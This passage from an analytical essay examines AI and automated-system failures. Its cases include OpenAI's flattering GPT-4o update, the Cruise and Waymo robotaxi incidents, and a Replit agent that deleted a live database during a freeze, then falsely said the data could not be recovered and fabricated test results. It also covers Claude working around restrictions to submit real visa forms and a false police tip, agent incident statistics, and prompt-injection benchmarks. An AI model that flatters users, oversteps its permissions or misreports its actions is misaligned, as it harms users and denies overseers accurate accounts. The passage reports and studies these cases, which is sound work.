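Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated evaluations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new model with those of people using the old one. The test users seemed to like the new model. But such tests rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they share much of the new reward signal's bias. As with refugee placement, the evaluation was likely to repeat the error in the system it was checking.

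Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, even though its published guidelines for the model discouraged it and employees had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company gave good metrics more weight than a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

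Many users shared screenshots of the flattery, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter post-mortem, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The explanation is plausible, but it comes only from OpenAI, which called it an early assessment, and outsiders can't check how much each reward signal counted.

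Long-term satisfaction is difficult to measure. Facebook once needed a very long test to find that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, so newer versions would have replaced the one being tested long before a test of that length ended.

### Why one failure lasted days and the other years

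Facebook and OpenAI both learned quickly how users reacted, but took longer to learn whether the system was good for users, if they learned it at all. Both cases fit the pattern Goodhart's law describes. OpenAI reversed its change within a week, while Facebook kept the extra weight on the angry emoji for about three years.

Chatbot flattery was easy to expose because a user could recognise an absurd compliment and post a screenshot that others would understand. But a Facebook user who saw an angry post could not tell whether it was there because of the ranking, a friend's taste or the day's news. Only Facebook could compare millions of feeds, and it kept secret how much each reaction counted in the ranking. According to Merrill and Oremus, the company told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes", when they counted five times as much. The public learned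 the real figure from leaked documents in 2021, a year after Facebook had stopped counting the angry reaction.

Facebook's own staff had good evidence by 2019, so visibility was not the only difference between the two cases. Staff disagreed about whether the company should treat some emotions as worse than others, and some pointed out that anger can be important to protests against corrupt governments. Facebook also feared losing engagement that it had only just begun to recover. OpenAI, by contrast, could return to a recent version of its model and was facing public ridicule.

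OpenAI might have been much slower to respond to a milder fault. If a chatbot praises everyone's plans only slightly too much, users have few screenshots worth sharing. Someone would have to compare many conversations to detect the fault, and OpenAI holds those records.

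## Driverless taxis at Cruise and Waymo

A driverless taxi, or *robotaxi*, makes its mistakes on public streets, often in front of cameras. Its software estimates from sensor data what is around the car, predicts how nearby people and vehicles will move, and chooses the car's next movement. Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both ran robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. In the failures described here, cars from both companies drove on when they should have stayed still, partly because of features meant to keep them out of other vehicles' way.

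### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman started crossing a San Francisco street against the signal and stopped in traffic. A human driver hit her, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in another lane, and fled. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet, and came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

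*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, reconstructs these events from two reviews that Cruise commissioned, one of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one of the technology by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software classified the collision as a side impact, and it responded to side impacts by pulling over.

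Pulling over is normally sensible. A car stopped in a traffic lane blocks the road and may be hit from behind, so engineers design robotaxis to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually a stop somewhere out of the way. Whether that is safer depends on what is under the car. Suppose that staying in the lane carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. Pulling over carries a 1 in 100,000 chance if nobody is trapped, but is certain to cause serious injury if somebody is. If *p* is the chance that someone is trapped, pulling over is safer only when

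*p* + (1 − *p*)/100,000 < 1/10,000, which means *p* must be below about 1 in 11,000

On these invented figures, a car with a flat tyre should pull over. A car that has just hit a pedestrian should stay where it is, even if its sensors detect nobody underneath, because the sensors are unlikely to be reliable enough to justify moving. Cruise's software did not detect the woman under the car, so it effectively treated *p* as zero.

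Koopman's later article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian. Cruise could also have prevented the dragging by making its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, though this would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane for longer.

### What Cruise told regulators

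Cruise's remote assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but its crisis team worked it out only early the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met the company later that morning. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to a statement by Cruise, one reason the DMV gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at that meeting. Cruise said it had tried to share a full 45-second video, but "internet connectivity issues" meant that regulators received only part of it (Electrek, 2024). A poor connection could explain the incomplete video, but not why nobody described the dragging aloud.

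Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to change how the software responded after a collision. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 California's utilities regulator fined Cruise $112,500. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, fined it $1.5 million for incomplete reports under the agency's standing order on automated-vehicle crashes. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

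### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around one. It passed close to children getting off and then passed the stop arm, according to the document the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued when it opened an investigation that October. The agency thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

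The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check footage from its buses. A district police official told Fox 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*) that bus drivers had reported nothing, but the cameras had recorded a series of violations by Waymo vehicles. By 20 November the district had counted 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week.

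Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains one cause. The cars already had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could drive on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the fault came from the combination of the two, as with OpenAI's flattering update.

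Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

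In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD (2025) said that five of the 19 violations had happened after the company wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo declined to pause operations during those hours.

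### Why one update was not enough

The five violations in November are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars may not have received it until the 17th, but later violations are stronger evidence. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and had issued 25 tickets by early March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported another violation on 25 March. The district's total therefore grew by about six in the 16 weeks after its letter, much more slowly than before. School holidays account for some of the slowdown, but the update probably helped.

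One of the later cases had a different cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. These are preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November update had changed the software so that cars no longer put courtesy to the bus ahead of staying still, but it could not correct a false answer about whether the bus's signals were on.

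Waymo's taxis may also have trouble recognising the buses' signals. A spokesperson told The Independent that Waymo had collected data with the district on buses' "various light patterns and conditions". Several faults can produce the same violation, and a test for one can pass while the others remain. More than one fault may have been present from the start. Austin's count begins in August, before the faulty release had reached most of the fleet, and includes more violations than the 12 citations Waymo linked to that release's fault.

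NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the fix. By Austin's count most happened before, so the two must be counting different sets of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing treats the totals as confidential, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. The inquiry does not establish that the fix failed, and the NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause of the Austin incidents.

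### The same fault in every car

Waymo estimated in its recall report that 100% of the vehicles covered had the defect. Robotaxis running the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation, whereas human drivers' mistakes vary more. A large fleet also encounters rare situations regularly. Waymo's fleet drives about two million miles a week, so a fault that appears once in a million miles would occur about twice a week. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 100 years to drive a million miles and might never encounter it.

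Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that people who get a ticket for passing a school bus tend not to do it again. "The Waymos were not learning," he said. A robotaxi that gets a ticket keeps driving the same way until engineers find the cause and release new software. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, faster than a driving school could retrain that many people. This speed is an advantage only if the update is right, since the August release had also spread the fault to the fleet.

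Waymo has had other fleet-wide faults. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that, on faster roads, could slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June 2026.

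That precaution resembles what Austin had asked for. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to take its cars off the road, and notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in them. If robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, suspending them for eight hours a day would push some passengers into more dangerous cars. That is a reason to refuse a complete pause, but not to refuse safety drivers or routes that avoid bus stops at the times children use them.

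### Crash rates per mile

The case for robotaxis rests on studies that compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers. The best evidence concerns Waymo, and its own researchers produced much of it. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo studied 7.1 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later paper on automated driving systems (ADS), summarises their results. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. A follow-up covering 56.7 million miles compared 11 types of crash and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

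To make the comparison fair, Kusano and colleagues adjusted for the type of vehicle and road, and for underreporting, because people often don't tell the police about minor crashes, whereas robotaxi companies must report theirs to the regulator. Suppose police records show 2 human injury crashes per million miles, the true number is 3, and the robotaxis have 0.6. The robotaxis' rate is then 70% lower without the correction for underreporting and 80% lower with it. An error in the correction would change the size of such a large advantage, but only a very large error could reverse it.

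Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, which Waymo staff helped to write. The study compared claims against Waymo with those against human drivers, adjusted for the areas where the cars drove.

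| Human benchmark | Fewer property-damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest cars, with modern driver-assistance features | 86% | 90% |

Waymo's cars are new, but the second row indicates that better brakes and warning systems explain little of their advantage over the average car. However, liability claims leave out crashes for which nobody claims against Waymo.

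Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where Waymo operates. They do not show how the cars would perform in snow or on rural roads, or how safe other companies' robotaxis are.

Deaths are too rare to support a similar conclusion. A transport researcher at the Brookings Institution told The Texas Tribune in March 2026 that the fatality rate of autonomous vehicles was "already much lower" than that of human drivers. Waymo had passed 200 million miles the month before. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 2.7 deaths would be expected over 200 million miles. If deaths occur independently, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have none about 7% of the time, so even a record of no deaths would have been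 only moderate evidence of a lower fatality rate. The national rate also includes rural roads and highways, where Waymo has done little driving.

### Safer on average, with a new kind of failure

The overall rate of injury crashes can fall greatly while one type becomes more common. The table illustrates this with invented numbers of crashes per 100 million miles.

| Type of crash | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
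|---|---|---|
| Children hit near stopped school buses | 1 | 5 |
| All other injury crashes | 300 | 60 |
| Total | 301 | 65 |

These robotaxis have 78% fewer injury crashes but hit five times as many children near school buses. A city might still prefer them, but the parents of those children could reasonably object. Fixing the problem near school buses would make the robotaxis even better.

Waymo's bus violations have not affected its crash rate, because none in the public record led to a collision. Crash rates also exclude other problems. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. A police officer moved the car within two minutes, and officials said the blockage made no significant difference to the response.

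The crash studies also cannot test Waymo's claim that it handles school buses better than people do. The claim could be true, since five human drivers also passed the bus in the East Oltorf Street incident, four of them while the Waymo car was waiting. Testing it would require the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for human drivers on the same streets. Camera footage could supply much of this data, but Koopman warns in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that violations probably go unseen where buses have no cameras.

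A long safety record also combines the results of many software versions. The 7.1 million miles in the first crash study all came before the August 2025 release, so they could not have revealed a fault introduced in that release.

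## Software agents with access to live systems

A software agent can do whatever its accounts allow. This kind of *AI agent* is a language model that can use tools and credentials. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a web browser, a programming environment and a bank account as examples of tools. Credentials are the passwords and keys that other computers check before carrying out a command.

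An agent works in a loop. The model generates a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model generates the next command from that text. Someone who asks for a working web page may set off hundreds of commands and see few of them. In a 2024 case that Ezell and colleagues cite, an agent with remote access to its user's computer made the machine unusable by altering its system.

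A solver cannot return a plan that breaks one of its written constraints, but an agent can break a limit that its user types, such as "do not touch the database". The model usually follows such an instruction, but the instruction only influences what the model generates next. Permissions are closer to a solver's constraints, because a database rejects any command that the account giving it is not permitted to run.

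### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in plain language, and the agent wrote the program. After nine days he had an application built around a database of business contacts. Most of the public account of what followed comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

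According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) adds that he had told the agent not to change code without permission. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs counts eleven such instructions. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that it issued several consequential commands without separate approval for each.

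The agent then falsely told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier state, including "any database changes". The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent also fabricated test results and data.

A false claim that deleted data can't be recovered can do more damage than the deletion itself. A user who believes it may stop looking for a backup, or start rebuilding on top of data that a rollback could have restored. In this case Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog. Kumar and colleagues describe the event as real data loss, which was accurate until the data was recovered.

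News reports called the false statements a cover-up, and SFist (2025) quoted the agent as saying it had "panicked". That statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain its actions generates a plausible answer that may not describe what produced the earlier command. The agent may have lacked information about the rollback feature, or had that information and ignored it. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep logs of an agent's actions and reasoning for investigators, because public incident databases usually lack them.

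### Instructions, permissions and backups

Leo's Lightbulbs relays two explanations from Replit. The chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and said that such a deletion "should never be possible", which treats the agent's access as the problem. A spokesperson blamed the model's "hallucinations", meaning its tendency to generate false statements.

Hallucination describes the claim about recovery well, but it explains the deletion less well, because a model's mistake could delete live data only if the agent had permission to do so. Replit's fixes were also mainly about access. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* lists separate databases and safer rollbacks. Separate databases let an agent build and test a program on practice data without access to the real records.

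Permissions matter even if the model rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an agent runs 500 commands in a typical project, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying something important. The chance of a disaster is about 0.5% per project, so most users would never see one. Over 10,000 projects, about 50 would end in disaster. Clearer instructions that halved the error rate would still leave 25. Removing the agent's permission to delete live data would prevent every disaster that depends on it, however often the model makes the mistake.

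Replit could instead have required the user to approve each command, but with 500 requests per project, many people would start approving them unread, much as hospital staff stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Users would be more likely to take requests seriously if they appeared only before deletions and other irreversible steps. The software would have to identify those steps correctly, and it could not rely on the model alone to do so.

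Backups have a similar weakness if the agent can reach them. *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* (NewMaxx, March 2026) relays a report that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped out two and a half years of records. It also deleted snapshots, which are copies of a system saved at one moment and could have been used to restore the data. This could happen because an agent misunderstood a request or because a developer approved the wrong command. In either case, a copy held under credentials the agent did not have would have survived.

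### Forms submitted to real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several kinds of failure by its model Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request, but some identified themselves.

A model filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. According to Hoefer (2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*), Anthropic had asked the model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's live website and submitted it there. A department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that one application arrived in May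 and 19 in August, all through the public form. The official said that staff had processed none of them and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

In a second case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

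Anthropic puts most of the blame on a behaviour it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The company said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also cut live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*), which removes the opportunity there even if the training change fails.

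Persistence plausibly explains the visa forms, since the model kept going after its practice page failed. It explains the police tip less well. For that exercise, Anthropic had asked for tasks on arbitrary live pages, and a model that treats "send a tip" as an example task is doing roughly what the request describes. The exercise's designers had left out a constraint, much as Dantzig's diet program had no limit on salt.

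Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's task force on advanced AI described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told AI companies to report such incidents immediately. The known consequences support Anthropic's assessment, but the delay in finding the cases is more worrying. Anthropic discovered them in late September, more than four months after the first visa application. Earlier discovery could have prevented the other 19.

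Whether the visa case happened after deployment depends on what deployment means. Anthropic was testing the model and no customer was relying on it, so the failure came before deployment if the term means release to users. But the website was in everyday public use, and the State Department had not agreed to take part in a test. Similarly, a driverless prototype tested on a public road can cause a real collision before the car is for sale. Guidance that three US federal agencies issued in October avoids the problem. Hoefer explains that it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, even if nobody outside the developer is affected.

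The visa case is good evidence that an agent can turn to a live system when its practice environment breaks. It is a poor basis for estimating how often customers' agents do so, because tests may contain more broken pages and odd requests than ordinary work does. Customers may also give agents more powerful credentials than a tester would.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues collected public reports of such events, disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026, in the Agent Incident Registry. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic demonstrations, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needed a working link and a word-for-word quotation that supported it. Another 52 leads did not meet this requirement and are not in the figures.

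The registry covers generative AI and physical machines that act on their own, such as robots. It leaves out other software that ranks people or decides who qualifies for something, so the UK's liver score and Michigan's fraud-detection system would not appear in it. Each event gets one record, whether it affected one person or thousands.

Kumar and colleagues sorted the records by how each event became public and counted harm only when a real person or organisation had suffered actual consequences.

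| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness disclosed so that the vendor could fix it | 199 | 2 |
| Demonstration by researchers | 86 | 3 |

The Replit deletion is a safety failure in this sense, because nobody was trying to make the agent misbehave. However, the registry's subtotals imply that 44 of the 92 failures involved physical machines that did not use generative AI. In 38, a generative system took the action, and 34 of those caused harm. In the remaining ten, the system did not take the action itself.

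Of the 92 failures, 87 (95%) led to harm, but this doesn't measure how often agents' mistakes cause harm, because mistakes that do no damage or are caught by a safeguard rarely become public. For example, if agents made 10,000 serious mistakes and 100 caused harm, the true rate would be 1%. If 87 of the harmful mistakes and five of the harmless ones became public, 95% of the public cases would involve harm.

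The data have other weaknesses. One independent research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and leaving it out raises the share with harm from 24% to 31%. The searches were in English. One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked them while able to see the first person's answers, so nobody knows how often two people working separately would agree. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. The counts show which kinds of failure have happened, but the researchers warn against using them to estimate how often failures happen.

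### Harm and autonomy

The registry also classifies the 336 records by how independently the system acted. An *assistant* responds to a user but has no continuing task. An *approval-gated copilot* needs a person's confirmation before taking a consequential step. A *semi-autonomous* agent carries out a user's task without such confirmation, as Replit's did. A *fully autonomous* agent runs with nobody checking its actions as they happen.

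Harm occurred in 8% of the records for assistants and 54% of those for fully autonomous systems. This difference does not establish that autonomy made the systems more harmful, and the next table, which combines the registry's categories, shows why. Each entry gives the number of records with harm out of the total.

| Autonomy | All records | Attacks and failures in use | Disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations |
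|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated copilot | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most attacks and failures in use caused harm, but almost no disclosed weaknesses or demonstrations did. The overall percentage of records involving harm varies between levels mainly because the proportion of each type of record varies. Attacks and failures in use make up 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous systems, but 7 of the 83 for assistants, which security researchers have studied heavily.

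The same gap can appear between two products that cause harm equally often. In an invented example, each product runs a million tasks and causes harm ten times, but researchers publish 115 harmless demonstrations of weaknesses in the first product and eight in the second. Harm then appears in 10 of the first product's 125 records (8%) and 10 of the second's 18 (56%).

As a rough correction, Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares in the full catalogue as if every autonomy group had the same mix of sources. The shares became 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous systems and 45% for fully autonomous ones, which removed most of the gap. The copilot figure rests on very few field cases, so the correction does not establish that the groups are equally safe.

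The labels create another difficulty because the researchers based them on how independently the system acted in the event, regardless of what its makers advertised. When an approval step works, the user rejects the bad command and there is usually nothing to report, so the registry misses cases in which less autonomy prevented harm.

Autonomy may well increase the risk of destructive actions. A request for approval before the deletion could have saved Lemkin's database, if he had read the request. To measure the effect, researchers could run the same agent on the same tasks in an environment where mistakes do no damage, with and without an approval step, and count the destructive actions each way.

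### A benchmark with an attacker in every case

Developers test agents on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks scored in a standard way. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with the benchmark InjecAgent, which pairs each of 17 tools that a user might ask for with each of 62 attacks, giving 1,054 cases. In each case, the tool returns a result containing an attacker's instruction, and the benchmark measures whether the agent follows it. This kind of attack is called *indirect prompt injection*.

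All 1,054 cases therefore test the same kind of failure. They represent three of the registry's 12 types of system: office assistants (434 cases), browser agents (434) and coding agents (186). None resembles the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, so an agent could resist every attack in InjecAgent and still delete a database during a freeze.

InjecAgent's designers set out to study injection, so this is not a defect in the benchmark. It becomes a problem if a company treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe to connect to live systems. The comparison also covers only one benchmark, and others have a wider scope. AgentDojo, for example, has 97 ordinary tasks alongside 629 security cases. But Kumar and colleagues note that AgentDojo's security cases are also attacks, and that the AgentHarm benchmark tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

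The number of cases in a benchmark need not match the number of records in the registry. Attacks deserve many tests, since attackers look for whatever still works. Ordinary failures need their own tests, in which developers vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the options for recovery. One test could give an agent access to a database during a freeze and check whether the data change. Another could delete some records, leave a working backup, and ask the agent whether anyone can restore them. A third could stop a practice form from loading and check whether the agent reports the problem or looks for the real form.

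## How incidents are recorded and classified

Most AI failures that become public do so because somebody notices harm and reports it, as Jason Lemkin did after Replit's agent deleted his database. Editors or software at incident databases then decide whether the event counts as an incident, whether it has already been recorded and what caused it. The rules differ between incident databases, so the same failure can be listed as an incident in one, listed as a hazard in another and missing from a third.

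### From an event to a record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of harms linked to AI. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes reports from incidents. A *report* is a source document, such as a news story or court filing, while an *incident* is the editors' own numbered summary of an event and can have many reports.

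Suppose an editor receives a story about the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. The editor first searches for an existing record of the event. If there is none, the story must give adequate evidence of a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or near harm, and a causal link between the system and the harm. There is no causal link if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. A human driver had thrown the woman into the robotaxi's path, so some of her injuries might have happened anyway, but she would not have been dragged. The dragging is enough to establish the link because the AI system does not have to be the only cause.

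The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in four fields. Under the AIID's rules, Cruise would be both the developer and the deployer, pedestrians would be the harmed group, and the implicated system would be an automated driving system. The editor dates the incident to the day of the collision, regardless of when the story appeared. Later stories about the suspended permits, the recall and the fines go into the same record.

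AIID editors record what sources allege and do not investigate it. A record of the Cruise crash based on the first day's coverage could have left out that the car dragged the pedestrian, which Cruise's own crisis team worked out only the next morning. Editors can also add incidents long after they happen. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, notes that the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 did not all happen in those months, so a chart of incidents by date of entry would partly reflect how much work the editors did in each period.

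### Three definitions of an incident

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the AIID's definition with those of two other public collections, the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, with an AI system implicated | A sudden public event that causes or could cause harm | An event in which AI leads to harm (*incident*) or plausibly could (*hazard*) |
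| Source | Public documents and submissions, edited by people | Public reports and submissions | News articles, labelled by language models |
| One entry | An event or bounded episode | An incident or controversy | A cluster of articles about one event |
| Near misses | Incidents, if something outside the system prevented the harm | Included as potential harm | Hazards |

The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the monitor gives the event the most common label. If one article describes an injury and two mention only a danger, the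 monitor classifies the event as a hazard, even if the first article is based on the best information.

The OECD's monitor collects articles for four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. News about the Cruise collision came out over more than a year, so a similar collision today could become several entries in the monitor but only one in the AIID.

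The AIID and the OECD also classify near misses differently. An OECD entry from December 2026 describes a scammer in Taiwan who used AI-generated images to ask an 81-year-old man for money, until bank staff and police stepped in. This is an incident under the AIID's rules, because people outside the AI system prevented the loss, but a hazard under the OECD's definitions, unless the man suffered some other harm.

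The AIID does not usually count an event as a near harm if the system's own safeguard prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that starts moving dangerously. The event is a near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the database, but also leaves it with little information about which safeguards work. The false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to a Philadelphia police site could qualify as a near harm, because it was stopped by the website's spam filter rather than by the system's own safeguard.

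The AIID also has a category for dangers that have not yet produced an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) calls these *issues* and reports that, two years after the database's launch, its review queue held a backlog of them. A paper showing that a type of model is open to attack counts as an issue until someone carries out the attack. Issues resemble the OECD's hazards, but a near miss can be a hazard for the OECD and an incident for the AIID, so adding the two databases' incident counts would combine different kinds of event.

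### When repeated failures count as one

AI systems often repeat the same failure. The AIID calls a new event a *variant* of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. By mid-January 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin at least 24 times. Editors could treat these violations as one episode or as variants of the first. But in the East Oltorf Street case that January, a remote assistant had wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off, and this different cause makes the case a poor fit for the variant label. Outsiders could not have learned the cause from camera footage alone, and it became public only when federal investigators published their preliminary findings.

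Incidents are harder to count when one system makes decisions about many people. Michigan's fraud-detection system wrongly accused about 40,000 people. Under the AIID's rules, one record could cover them all, because the accusations came from one system over a known period. Editors can add a separate record for a case with its own well-documented date, victim or response, such as Grant Bauserman's, which reached the state's supreme court. The same failure could produce one record, two or thousands, so the number of incidents is a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

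The start and end of an incident can also be unclear. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The date the algorithm began to affect decisions is uncertain, and the harm has no obvious end because many children went into foster care.

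### What the taxonomies record

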